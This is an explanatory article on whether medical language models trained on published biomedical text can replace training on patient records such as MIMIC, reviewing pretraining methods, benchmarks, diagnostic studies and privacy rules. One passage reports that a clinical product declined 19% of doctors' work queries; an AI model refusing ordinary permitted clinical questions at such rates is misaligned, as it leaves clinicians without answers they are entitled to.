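# Whether medical AI models trained on public biomedical text can substitute for patient data

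## Biomedical text, patient records and the models built from them

A medical language model is a computer program that takes in text about health or illness and returns text, labels or predictions. Developers train most of these models on biomedical text, the published writing about medicine, which includes journal abstracts, full articles, textbooks and guidelines. This text is plentiful, and much of it is free to read. Hospitals hold patient records (also called electronic health records), which cover everything a health system stores about a patient. These records are private, and each hospital keeps its own. If a model trained on publications could replace one trained on records, developers could avoid much of the legal and practical difficulty of collecting patient data. Whether it can depends on how the two kinds of material differ and what the patient data would have been used for.

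### Clinical text and the coded record

Part of a patient record is clinical text, the notes and reports that staff write while caring for someone. It reads very little like a journal. Take a man in hospital with heart failure, a condition in which the heart pumps too weakly and fluid collects in the lungs and legs. An abstract on his illness might contain this sentence (both examples here are invented):

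> Among adults hospitalised with acute decompensated heart failure, intravenous furosemide reduced dyspnoea and body weight within 48 hours of admission.

A junior doctor on the ward might write:

> 72M h/o CHF p/w SOB x3d, LE edema. Ran out of meds. No CP. Lasix 40 IV, good UOP, wt down 2kg. K low, repleted, recheck am.

The note describes a 72-year-old man with a history of congestive heart failure who presents with three days of shortness of breath and swollen legs. Lasix is a brand name for furosemide, UOP is urine output and K is potassium. Almost none of the fragments has a subject, and the "40" is missing its unit, milligrams. The doctor doesn't explain why potassium matters, because every colleague knows that furosemide lowers it. "No CP" means that the patient has no chest pain, so a program that only detects the term will wrongly conclude that he does. Rohanian, Nouriborji and colleagues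 (2024), in *Lightweight transformers for clinical natural language processing*, list spelling errors, non-standard grammar, personal style and words from other languages among the ordinary features of notes. The note also follows one man, and mentions that he ran out of tablets, whereas the abstract reports what happened to a group.

The other part is the coded record, which holds dated codes and numbers for diagnoses, drugs, laboratory values and the like. A few lines for the same stay might look like this:

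| Time | Kind | Entry | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2150-03-04 10:15 | Drug given | Furosemide, intravenous | 40 mg |
| 2150-03-04 18:00 | Laboratory | Potassium, blood | 3.2 mmol/L |
| 2150-03-05 06:30 | Laboratory | Potassium, blood | 3.9 mmol/L |
| 2150-03-07 | Diagnosis | ICD-10 code I50.23 | Acute on chronic systolic heart failure |

Diagnosis codes in patient records call for some caution because they usually come from billing. At the Boston hospital whose records make up MIMIC-IV, the best-known research database of this kind, trained coders read the signed notes and then assign up to 39 codes for a single stay. In *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*, Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023) warn researchers against treating the order of those codes as a ranking of importance. Because coders summarize the notes only after they are signed, a model meant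 to work on the first day of a stay can't use these codes.

### How the models learn

Pretraining is the first, long stage of training, in which a model learns to predict missing or next items in unlabelled data. Most early medical work was based on BERT, a model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) built at Google. Its training program picks 15% of the word pieces in a passage, hides most of them, and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its guesses improve. Present-day chatbots mostly learn by predicting the next word instead. With both methods, the correct answers are already in the text, so nobody has to label it and developers can use billions of words. A general model is one pretrained on a broad range of mostly web text, with no medical specialisation.

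Continued pretraining takes a finished model and trains it further on the same task, using specialised data. Huang, Altosaar and Ranganath (2019) did this with hospital notes in *ClinicalBERT*. Plain BERT correctly predicted 49.5% of the hidden word pieces in notes, compared with 85.7% after further training on other notes from the same hospital. Notes repeat headings and stock phrases, so some of the gain probably reflects format more than medicine. It still shows how much the notes differed from the Wikipedia articles and books BERT was first trained on.

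Fine-tuning is further training on examples with known answers for a particular task. Huang and colleagues labeled hospital stays by whether the patient was readmitted within 30 days, then trained their model to predict the label from the notes. They had about two million notes for pretraining and some 45,000 labeled stays for fine-tuning, a typical imbalance.

Zero-shot use skips that step. Someone pastes a discharge summary into a general model and asks whether the patient is likely to return to the hospital within a month, without giving any worked examples. In few-shot use, the person adds a few solved cases to the request.

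An embedding is a list of numbers that a model uses to represent a text or a patient. The model from Huang and colleagues turns a medical term into 768 numbers, and terms with related meanings, such as "renal failure" and "kidney failure", get similar lists. A simple statistical predictor can then use the numbers instead of the words. Embeddings are especially important for record models, which are foundation models (large models meant for reuse across many tasks) pretrained on patients' sequences of coded events. Of the 84 medical models that Wornow, Xu and colleagues (2023) reviewed in *The shaky foundations of large language models and foundation models*, 34 were record models. A record model takes in data like the table above, but extending over years, and typically outputs an embedding of the patient.

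Researchers usually grade predictions by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who had the outcome than to a random patient who did not. Suppose a model scores five patients' risk of returning to hospital within a month of discharge. The two who return had scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and the three who do not had scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The returning patient has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, all except the pair with 0.4 and 0.7. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

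The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing every score by ten would leave it at 0.83, but a doctor who read the first patient's new score of 0.09 as a nine per cent risk would be badly misled. The AUROC also does not show how many alarms would be false when the outcome is rare. In the data that Huang and colleagues assembled, readmission followed about one stay in fifteen, so they also measured how many readmissions the model caught when a fixed share of its alarms had to be correct.

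### PubMed and MIMIC

Two sources supply most of the text in this field. PubMed, a free index of the medical literature, has more than 40 million entries, which the National Library of Medicine's *MEDLINE/PubMed Citations* page describes as citations and abstracts, without full articles. The full articles are in a related archive, PubMed Central, which held 11.3 million articles in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *About PMC* page. Although these articles are free to read, the archive permits bulk downloading for text mining only within certain subsets, and many articles remain under copyright.

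Researchers who need patient records often use those of one hospital, the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Its intensive-care records form the core of MIMIC, the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) describes the version that most early language models used, which has about two million notes on about 38,600 patients treated between 2001 and 2012. Its successor, *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024), also includes emergency department records. Version 3.1 covers 364,627 people between 2008 and 2022, of whom 141,175 were seen only in the emergency department. It has fewer types of notes than MIMIC-III, with only discharge summaries and radiology reports.

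PubMed and PubMed Central contain far more text than the MIMIC patient notes. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2019), in *BioBERT*, counted 4.5 billion words in PubMed abstracts and 13.5 billion in PubMed Central articles. Althabiti, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining effective T5 generative models for clinical and biomedical applications*, counted roughly 2 billion words and word pieces in both versions of the MIMIC notes combined.

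MIMIC contains real patients' data, although its makers call it "publicly available", a phrase that has caused some confusion. The hospital's ethics board waived the requirement to ask for the patients' consent. Before release, the team removes names and the other identifiers listed in US privacy law. It also moves each patient's dates by a random amount into the years 2100 to 2200 while keeping the intervals intact, which explains the odd year in the table above. MIMIC's access instructions require researchers to take a course on research with human subjects and sign a use agreement that forbids passing the data to third parties. PhysioNet, the platform that distributes MIMIC, applies this rule to online language models in *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025). It strongly recommends running models locally, and any cloud service that researchers use must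 retain nothing.

Under PhysioNet's guidelines, researchers should also treat any model derived from MIMIC as sensitive and share it only under the original agreement. A model trained on MIMIC notes has learned from patient records, even if anyone can download it. Counting it as a success for public text would invalidate the comparison with patient data.

### The first medical language models

In 2019, Lee and colleagues created BioBERT by continuing BERT's pretraining on PubMed abstracts and PubMed Central articles; the version trained on abstracts alone took 23 days on eight graphics processors. That spring, Huang and colleagues and a second group, Alsentzer, Murphy and colleagues, independently did the same with MIMIC-III notes, and both used the name ClinicalBERT. The second group's paper, *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings* (2019), describes one version trained from BERT and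 another from BioBERT. In BioBERT, the words closest to "discharge" were "admission", "wave" and "sight"; in their clinical model, the closest words all related to moving patients through a hospital. Gu, Tinn and colleagues (2020), in *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing*, questioned whether to start from BERT. Its vocabulary came from Wikipedia and novels, so it broke "naloxone", a common antidote to opioid overdose, into "na-lo-xon-e". Their PubMedBERT (since renamed BioMedBERT) learned from PubMed alone, with a vocabulary to match, and did better on tasks drawn from the literature. Models pretrained on clinical notes did about as poorly on those tasks as ordinary BERT, so the difference between the two kinds of text reduces performance in both directions.

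These models are small by present standards, and general models that write fluent answers are now used for much of the same work. Developers still face the same choice as the builders of these models, between training on published biomedical text and training on patient records.

### Where patient data can enter

A model can receive patient data at four stages: pretraining, fine-tuning, use, and testing. People who disagree about whether public text can substitute for patient data are often talking about different stages.

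Public text can substitute for patient records in pretraining if a model pretrained without records does the job as well as one pretrained with them. This is easy to test for a language model, because a developer can change the pretraining text and keep everything else the same. The same comparison is not possible for a record model, because journals do not publish long sequences of coded events for individual patients. The test must instead be whether a different model, trained on prose, can make the same predictions.

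Fine-tuning usually requires labelled examples, and the labels are often facts about individual patients that published articles don't contain, such as which of a hospital's patients were readmitted within 30 days. To avoid using patient data, a developer can fine-tune on examples made from public material, such as examination questions, or skip fine-tuning and use the model zero-shot. Either approach can succeed only if the lack of local labels has little effect on performance.

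Even a model trained only on public text needs patient data when it is used, unless the question is general and concerns no particular patient. To summarise a man's hospital stay, for example, it must be given his notes, because PubMed doesn't contain his potassium results. Processing one record at a time on the hospital's own machines discloses much less than collecting a million records for training, though sending that record to an outside company brings back some of the privacy concern.

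Anyone who tests a medical model only on public material has to argue that good scores on examination questions or published abstracts predict good performance on real patients. The benchmark that Gu and colleagues assembled to compare biomedical models deliberately leaves out clinical notes, so a model could top its leaderboard without being tested on any. External validation is stricter because it tests a model on patients from a hospital or country that supplied none of its training data. Even within one hospital, testers need to keep the test material separate from the training data. Huang and colleagues did this by holding back a fifth of the admissions in each run. Alsentzer and colleagues left some test notes in the pretraining data and judged the effect negligible, which is plausible at that scale but remains an assumption.

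A single system can need patient data at some stages and not at others. A hospital might take a general model pretrained without patient records and skip fine-tuning, but it would still need discharge summaries for the model to condense and several hundred real cases to check its output against.

There are three views on how much of this patient data a developer needs. The first is that public text is enough, because a model trained on the literature and the web already has the medical knowledge and needs only the patient's details when someone uses it. The second is that models must learn from patient records, because notes and coded histories contain regularities that nobody publishes. This is the main argument for pooling, which means combining records from many hospitals to train one model. The third, intermediate view is that a model trained on public text needs only local adaptation,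 a modest amount of further training on records from the hospital that will use it. Those records never have to leave the hospital.

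## The view that public text is enough

The case for public text is that doctors learn from it too. A student reads in a textbook that furosemide lowers potassium, and a cardiologist learns about a new heart-failure drug from a trial report or a guideline. Doctors publish what they discover so that other hospitals can use it. A general model is trained on a large part of everything people have written, so its training data repeats this material many times, in abstracts, textbooks, lecture notes, patient leaflets and forum arguments. Only the patient's details are missing, and the user supplies them. If the user provides the ward note on the 72-year-old man with swollen legs, which records his low potassium, the model can identify the likely cause without having been trained on his record or anyone else's.

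This reasoning could fail because some of what clinicians know may never be published. A model may also not retain a fact from its training text, or may retain it but fail to apply it to a long, messy patient record. Only tests can show whether a model retains and applies what it was trained on, so people who hold this view rely mostly on test results. They also point to the practical advantages of public text, which would matter even if patient records were slightly better training material.

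### Privacy, cost and updating

A model trained on a hospital's records may memorise parts of them, which is one reason to treat models derived from MIMIC as sensitive. A record supplied in the prompt leaves the model unchanged, and the operator can delete it once the answer comes back. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, 2026) describes using this approach to turn 300,720 MIMIC discharge summaries into tables. The team used fixed rules for the simplest sections and sent the rest to two of Google's cheaper Gemini models, on terms that forbade Google to keep any of it. The work cost €1,895, or about 0.6 cents per summary. Three doctors checked samples of the models' output against the original notes and judged between 92.2% and 99.8% of the items correct, depending on the section. Developers had previously trained BERT on notes to teach it ward abbreviations, but the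 Gemini models needed no explanation of them.

Some hospitals do not allow even this. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* used records already stripped of names, but most hospital records still contain them. *Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance* used the records of patients with myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. Privacy requirements kept the researchers from sending anything to outside companies, so they compared only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This restriction is less of a drawback than it used to be, because in diagnostic tests by Schwethelm and colleagues, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.6 did about as well as Google's hosted models. But running such a model takes hardware, and the same team gave up on local models for its 300,720 summaries because it would have needed too much.

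Renting a model saves a hospital mostly on development, since somebody else has paid to build it. A specialised model can be cheaper to run. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* describes MedGemma, Google's family of open medical models, and reports a 500-fold difference in computing cost between a small MedGemma and the most expensive model in the comparison. That difference would matter a great deal for a narrow task repeated millions of times.

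A second hospital can also start using a general model without first collecting its own training data. When a guideline changes, a user can quickly paste the new one into the prompt, whereas a model trained on ten years of prescriptions has mostly learned the old practice. General models also improve without any effort from hospitals. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* describes an experiment with AMIE, a medical system that Google built on its older Gemini 1.5 Flash model by adding specialised training and a second component that checks plans against guidelines. These additions helped the older model considerably, but the advantage almost vanished when Google's researchers moved them to the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. The additions were not patient records, so the experiment doesn't show that the benefit of records would shrink in the same way, but it does explain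 why some developers would rather wait for the next general model than specialise the present one.

### From examinations to patients

The first evidence that models had learned medicine came from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US licensing examination. In late 2022, Google's Med-PaLM answered about two-thirds of them correctly, a little above the usual pass mark of around 60%. Within a year GPT-4, a general model, reached about 90% using a prompting method called Medprompt. Medprompt shows the model similar solved questions, has it write out its reasoning, and combines its answers from several runs with the options in different orders. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* cites Medprompt as evidence that prompting alone could match or exceed specialised medical fine-tuning on the standard tests. By 2026 the best general models were scoring above 95%, and MedQA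 was no longer very useful for comparing them.

Medical exams test what every doctor should know, which is also what writers repeat most often, so questions about the literature as a whole are harder. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025) used questions drawn from systematic reviews, which gather and weigh all the studies on one clinical question. GPT-5 answered 67.8% correctly, against 60.3% for the much smaller GPT-4o-mini, but it classified the quality of the evidence correctly only 38.8% of the time. Both models did better on reviews that other papers had cited often. How well a model learns a finding therefore seems to depend on how often the finding is repeated, and a model may learn little about one that is sound but obscure. Accuracy improved substantially when the researchers supplied relevant context, so the remedy is to put the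 literature in the prompt alongside the patient's details. That keeps records out of training, but the model must then rely more on interpreting the text it is given than on recalling facts.

Tests on real cases are better evidence. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers et al., 2026) describes MIRA, an agent built on two general OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and o1-preview. An agent is a system in which the model chooses its own actions one after another. MIRA works on the cases of real MIMIC-IV patients in a simulated hospital record system. A second model plays the patient and answers questions using only the history that doctors recorded. MIRA orders blood tests and scans, receives the results on file for that patient, then names a diagnosis and enters treatment orders. On 574 cases covering eight diseases, it agreed with the hospital's discharge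 diagnosis 88.9% of the time. On 311 of these cases, MIRA reached 87.8%, compared with 78.1% for four board-certified doctors using the same simulator. A second group of six doctors, most of them still in training, reached 71.1%.

The margin probably overstates MIRA's advantage over the doctors. They worked in a simulator, through typed conversation, and ordered only 28.3% of the blood tests in the original records, while MIRA ordered 51.1%. Ordering another test takes a person time but takes a model almost none. MIRA was also weak on pneumonia (72.4%) and urinary infections (77.6%), although the doctors found those difficult too. MIRA's own score is more useful here than the margin. The system was built on general models that are now outdated, and it got nearly nine in ten diagnoses right across several hundred real records.

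AMIE has done well on realistic simulated cases. Google's researchers had actors play patients in 100 scenarios, each covering several visits by text chat, and compared the system with 21 primary care doctors. Specialist reviewers rated AMIE's first-visit plan appropriate in 95% of cases and the doctors' plan in 72%, according to The Decoder.

Results across the field are less favourable. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no detectable difference between generative AI and doctors overall, but found that AI did worse than expert doctors. The reviewers judged 76% of those studies to be at high risk of bias, which weakens both findings equally.

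### General models against clinical products

If medical specialisation still added much, commercial products made for doctors ought to beat general chatbots. In June 2026 Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone Health in New York published a comparison in *Nature Medicine* that pointed the other way. They took two products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, and set them against three general models. Dennstädt, in *Medicine*, an article for the German technology site heise, gives the scores:

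| System | MedQA (%) | HealthBench (out of 100) | Doctors' own queries (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, consists of 5,000 health conversations. The model writes one reply to each, and a grader checks the reply against criteria that doctors wrote in advance. The benchmark measures how well a model advises someone who describes a problem in a chat. The conversations are hypothetical, so a high score is weak evidence of how well a model reads a chart. In *MedHELM*, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) add that the criteria reward exhaustive and cautious answers, and that a single reply leaves out the back-and-forth a doctor would want from an assistant.

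The NYU team used 500 questions from each of the two public tests. According to Spichak (2026) in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, peer reviewers objected that the general models might have been trained on the answers. The team responded by adding the third test, which consists of 100 queries that doctors had typed into the hospital's own GPT service while working. Twelve doctors graded the replies, three to each reply, without knowing which system had written them. They found no significant difference in safety between the systems. UpToDate Expert AI declined to answer 19% of the queries, while the general models declined between 1% and 3%.

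OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, alleging an undisclosed conflict of interest, and Oermann stood by the work. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) then reversed the order. In that study, 149 doctors compared pairs of anonymous answers to 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence, each judging questions from their own specialty. Each system's score was the share of comparisons it won minus the share it lost. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 points, Claude Opus 4.8 −1.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. GPT-5.5's low score may be partly due to length, since its answer was the shorter one in 83% of its comparisons and the graders tended to favour longer answers.

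OpenEvidence ran the survey for this second study and paid the doctors, and only 1.2% of the 12,000 it contacted completed the evaluation. Feng and colleagues have no affiliation with the company and fixed their analysis in advance. Both studies drew their questions from users of the kind of system that won, and doctors may well ask chatbots and reference tools different sorts of questions. That can't fully explain why the studies disagree, because Feng and colleagues also tried 187 HealthBench questions, and their doctors again preferred OpenEvidence, by a smaller margin. The NYU team had used a panel of AI models to grade answers to HealthBench questions and found OpenEvidence 25 points behind GPT-5.2. The grading method and the versions tested presumably account for some of the remaining difference.

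The dispute matters less to the question of patient data than the amount of debate suggests. Spichak describes OpenEvidence as a model trained on medical literature, and neither company publishes how its product works. As far as anyone outside can tell, both sides rely on published text and differ in how they select and present it. A win for either is compatible with the view that public text is enough, and neither study included a model known to have been trained on patient records. The NYU researchers also did not conclude that hospital data is unnecessary. According to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, they suggest that hospitals develop their own models from institutional data and use general ones alongside them for less sensitive work.

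These comparisons are also hard to interpret because the systems differ in many ways at once. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that medical models, except one version of MedGemma, did not outperform several general ones. It warns against concluding that medical training is useless, since the general models were also larger and newer.

### The objection from real records

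An examination question includes the relevant facts, leaves out most of the irrelevant ones, and usually lists the possible answers. A doctor starts with a patient's complaint and has to decide what to find out. Skill at answering examination questions does not necessarily transfer to the doctor's task, and in 2024 there was good evidence that it didn't.

Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, assembled the records of 2,400 MIMIC patients who came to the emergency department with abdominal pain and had appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or diverticulitis (an inflamed bowel pouch). MIMIC's data rules barred the team from sending records to GPT-4 or Med-PaLM, so they tested Meta's open model Llama 2 and four models derived from it, some of which had matched ChatGPT on medical exams.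 On a sample of 80 patients, with every relevant result supplied, German doctors in training averaged 87.5% and a more senior American doctor scored 92.5%. The models averaged 16 to 25 points less than the doctors. The three models still in the study lost roughly another 11 to 13 points when they had to request examinations and tests themselves.

The errors were often elementary. The team gave the models a laboratory result with its normal range and asked whether it was low, normal or high. Llama 2 Chat recognised only 26.5% of the low results. Changing the order of the same information changed that model's accuracy on pancreatitis by up to 18 points. Models often diagnosed better from a single type of test than from the full set, so a doctor would have needed a good guess at the diagnosis to know which results to show them.

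In November 2026 an overlapping team returned to the same benchmark with current models. Schwethelm and colleagues also built a larger test from MIMIC in which the model requests its own information, this time with 10,000 cases and 19 diagnoses. A selection of the results, with those of Hager and colleagues for comparison:

| Model | Year of test | All information supplied | Model requests information |
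|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 2024 | 58.8% | 45.5% |
| WizardLM | 2024 | 65.1% | 53.9% |
| OASST | 2024 | 67.8% | 54.9% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 2026 | 82.0% | 51.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2026 | 86.7% | 83.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2026 | 88.7% | 87.9% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 2026 | 90.4% | 83.6% |

The middle column shows the clearer improvement. The larger models of 2026 score in the range that doctors reached in 2024, although the doctors saw only 80 of the cases and nobody has repeated their part of the study. The last column mixes two tests. The newer one has far more diagnoses, which makes it harder, but it also gives the model the list of 19 candidates, which makes it easier. Even so, Gemini 3.5 Flash's score fell by less than one point, a much smaller drop than those of 2024. The exception is Qwen3.5 2B, the smallest model in the table, which does well when given an assembled case but badly when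 it has to assemble the case itself, partly because it keeps repeating requests. The old objection still applies for a hospital that wants to run a small model on its own machines.

A model can also name the right disease without working safely. Guidelines on pancreatitis call for blood tests that measure inflammation, pancreatic enzymes and severity. Gemini 3.5 Flash obtained at least one result of each type in 94.4% of the pancreatitis cases. Qwen3.6, in the mode where it reasons at length before acting, did so in 19.9%, though its overall diagnostic accuracy was 82.6%. A doctor who relied on it would often have the right diagnosis but not know how ill the patient was. MIRA's treatment record is more reassuring. A board-certified doctor reviewed 56 of its cases and found no dose unsuited to the patient's kidney function, which is hard to achieve without reading laboratory values correctly.

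Two features of the MIMIC tests probably inflate the models' scores. First, the cases are selected. For the 2026 benchmark, a clinician chose conditions that the available tests could identify, and the team then filtered for admissions with enough evidence on file. Of 300,720 admissions, 27,963 qualified. Second, the patient histories come from discharge summaries, which doctors write after the stay, when they know the diagnosis. Schwethelm and colleagues acknowledge that these summaries may leave out distracting observations and rival hypotheses.

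Patient notes from MIMIC could also have been in a model's training data. OpenAI and its competitors do not disclose what they train on, and thousands of researchers hold copies of MIMIC. If a model was trained on some of these notes, the view that public text is enough would lose its strongest evidence. Ferber and colleagues think this unlikely because access requires registration, but they cannot rule it out and treat their results as a possible upper bound.

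### Clinical work beyond diagnosis

Most hospital paperwork does not involve diagnosis. MedHELM, a project led from Stanford, was an attempt to measure how well language models handle this other work. Bedi and colleagues worked with 29 clinicians to list 121 tasks, from writing discharge instructions to finding billing codes, and matched the list with 35 benchmarks. They cite a finding that only 5% of earlier evaluations of language models in health care had used real patient records. Twelve of the 13 benchmarks they built from scratch use such records. They keep 14 of the 35 benchmarks private to protect patients and to stop developers from training on the data.

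They tested nine models that were current in early 2025. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' averages ranged from 0.76 to 0.89 for communicating with patients, 0.74 to 0.85 for writing notes, 0.61 to 0.76 for decision support, and 0.53 to 0.63 for administration. The best single result was in extracting specified facts from notes. Some of the worst were in calculating medical scores from a patient's notes, turning a researcher's question into a database query, and assigning diagnosis codes for billing.

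The high scores for writing are somewhat uncertain. Three AI models graded the free-text tasks, and the team checked their grades against clinicians' on only 56 answers. Agreement was 0.47, where 1 is perfect. Clinicians agreed with one another no better (0.43), but with so few answers, the true figure for the AI graders could plausibly be anywhere between 0.10 and 0.69. The low scores for billing codes and database queries are more reliable because a program can check those answers.

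Newer models have since moved up the public leaderboard. On 5 February 2026, GPT-5 led with a win rate of 0.703, just ahead of o4-mini at 0.697 (Good Judgment Open, 2026). A model's win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons with other models that it wins. This share would stay the same if every model improved equally, so it cannot show whether models still do poorly on the tasks where they were weak.

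A second large benchmark, BRIDGE, produced similar results on a wider set of records. It has 87 tasks based on real clinical text in nine languages. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* reports that even the strongest commercial models among the 95 tested were unreliable at tasks resembling everyday documentation. The *BRIDGE* leaderboard has since grown to 107 models, but the commercial ones it names, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are well behind the current generation. AI diagnosis changed so much between 2024 and 2026 that these results may no longer hold.

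This evidence greatly weakens the objection that examination skill does not carry over to diagnosing common acute illnesses, at least for larger models. The objection is stronger for coding, calculation and database work, where the latest detailed scores come from older models and part of the difficulty lies in rules and table layouts that a medical textbook doesn't cover. It also still applies to patient outcomes. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not surprised that the general models won the NYU comparison, told Spichak that there is not yet enough evidence to claim that any of these systems improves outcomes. Testing this will require patient data, even if training does not. Nearly all the diagnostic tests also concern an illness the patient already has, with signs of it in the text, whereas much of the case for training on records concerns predicting what will happen to a patient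 next.

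## The view that models must learn from patient records

Medical students learn from textbooks, but they also spend years on hospital wards before they can practise alone. Supporters of training on patient records think a language model needs an equivalent of that experience. An influential version of this argument comes from a Stanford University group that includes Michael Wornow, Jason Fries and Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine and chief data scientist of Stanford's hospital system. The group's main evidence is its 2023 review of 84 medical models.

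### Shah's complaint

Shah said on the medical podcast NEJM AI Grand Rounds (2024) that people ask a general model to summarize a patient's record even though the model "has never seen a patient record" and nobody has shown it what a good summary looks like.

Part of this complaint is that a language model's output resembles its pretraining text, which for most models did not include patient records. The rest is about fine-tuning. Shah gave the example of an early GPT model that, when asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, would reply with a similar request, such as "explain gravity to a six-year-old", until people trained it on examples of proper answers. He thinks nobody has done the same for clinical work.

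Fixing the two problems would take very different amounts of patient data. Pretraining uses millions of notes, but a hospital might need only a few thousand records, paired with summaries its doctors approve of, to teach a model the form of a good summary. Someone could therefore accept the point about fine-tuning and still see no need to pretrain on records.

The podcast's hosts, Raj Manrai and Andrew Beam, objected that OpenAI does not disclose GPT-4's training data, which may well include patient records. Shah agreed that nobody outside the company knows, and said he was sure only about open models such as Meta's Llama. The hosts also pointed out that hospitals keep records largely to get paid, and that the records sometimes only loosely reflect how ill the patient is. A model trained on them would learn how health care operates, which is not quite the same as learning medicine.

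Shah said records are the best training data for a model that prepares bills, but conceded that for one that practises medicine he would start with textbooks and guidelines, then add records selected for quality, to teach "care as it should be, not care as it is". This position is more moderate than the complaint suggests, but he did not address on the podcast the problem of how to select good records. If the selectors keep only those in which doctors followed the guidelines, the records will teach the model less that it could not learn from the guidelines themselves.

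He also wants hospitals to own the resulting model. In his thought experiment, ten health systems and the five largest medical publishers jointly train a model on the literature and then on selected records, and release it to the public. His reasons were mainly cost and independence from technology companies, and they would hold even if the model were no more accurate than a commercial one.

Newer models have weakened the part of the complaint about pretraining. For example, Google's Gemini models turned MIMIC discharge summaries into tables without fine-tuning, and doctors found few errors in the samples they checked. But a discharge summary is already a doctor's condensed account of the stay. Deciding what to keep from a hundred raw notes is harder, and closer to what Shah had in mind.

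### What the 2023 review counted

Wornow and colleagues covered 84 models published before March 2023, of which 50 were language models for medical text and 34 were models for patient records. Of the language models, 23 were trained mainly on clinical text, 24 on biomedical text and 3 on general academic writing.

Nearly all of the 50 language models that Wornow and colleagues reviewed were trained on MIMIC-III, PubMed or both. Together these sources contain about 18.5 billion words, almost all from PubMed and its archive. Wornow and colleagues pointed out that a model cannot learn what neither source contains, and that MIMIC-III's notes stop in 2012, so they don't cover later diseases or treatments. The few models trained on large private collections seemed to perform best, but their makers had not released them.

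The reviewers were more worried about how the models had been tested. Roughly half of the language models were not tested on clinical text in the papers that introduced them. Their developers had mostly tested them on passages from PubMed. Stanford HAI's *The Shaky Foundations of Foundation Models in Healthcare* (2023), a summary by four members of the team, adds that none of the models trained mainly on biomedical text had learned from any clinical text either. Using their scores as a guide to hospital work meant relying on an untested assumption. But the count covers only the original papers, and other researchers later tested several of these models, including BioBERT, on clinical notes.

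The 34 record models had different problems. Of these, 27 used only coded entries, 3 combined codes with notes and 4 used notes alone. Most were trained on one hospital system's private data or on a small public collection, and MIMIC-III was again the most popular. Insurance claims covered far more people (170 million in one American database) but in less detail. Few teams had released their models, so another hospital usually had to train its own copy before it could check the results. Hospitals also use codes differently, so a model that depends on them is hard to use elsewhere. The DescEmb model reduces this difficulty by replacing each code with its description in words.

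The review was not systematic. The team followed citations from a sample of recent papers, added others by hand, and says it may have missed some. Papers that cite one another often share datasets, so this method could overstate how dominant MIMIC and PubMed were, although hardly any clinical notes outside MIMIC were open to researchers at the time.

Wornow and colleagues also left out general models such as ChatGPT, because these tended to do worse than specialised models on medical tasks. They argued that their criticisms applied to general models anyway, since passing a licensing examination does not show that a model can answer the questions doctors have at work. This is a fair point about testing. The claim that general models do worse is much weaker now, because it rested on two studies of GPT-3 and other models from that period. The reviewers called it an open question whether specialised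 models would still be needed as general ones improved.

### Six claimed benefits and how to test them

Wornow and colleagues sorted the many promises that supporters had made for medical foundation models into six groups. For each group, they proposed tests that would be more useful to a hospital than the usual scores.

| Claimed benefit | Proposed test |
|---|---|
| More accurate predictions | Accuracy among the patients that staff have time to help; whether stated risks match real ones in each patient group |
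| Less need for labelled examples | Accuracy with a stated number of examples, including none; hours of labelling saved |
| Simpler and cheaper deployment | Computing cost and staff time saved on each new tool |
| New abilities, such as drafting an insurance appeal | A defined use with a measured benefit to patients or staff |
| Handling several kinds of data at once | Tasks that require both notes and coded values |
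| Control through ordinary language | User studies of satisfaction, time taken and skill required |

The first test is how many of the patients with the highest scores would really have returned to hospital. If a nurse can phone ten patients a day to keep them from returning, the hospital needs to know this number for the top ten. AUROC also depends on how well a model orders the thousands of patients the nurse will never phone, so a model with a better AUROC can be the worse choice for this job.

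The reviewers found good evidence that both the language models and the record models improved accuracy and, fairly often, that the record models needed fewer labels. They found very little evidence of any other benefit. To show how far the evidence was from the promises, they compared the claim that a model accurately finds medical terms in 2,000 MIMIC discharge notes with the claim that a whole health system should use it to identify patients at risk of suicide. Many published results were like the first claim, but a hospital would need evidence much closer to the second before buying a model.

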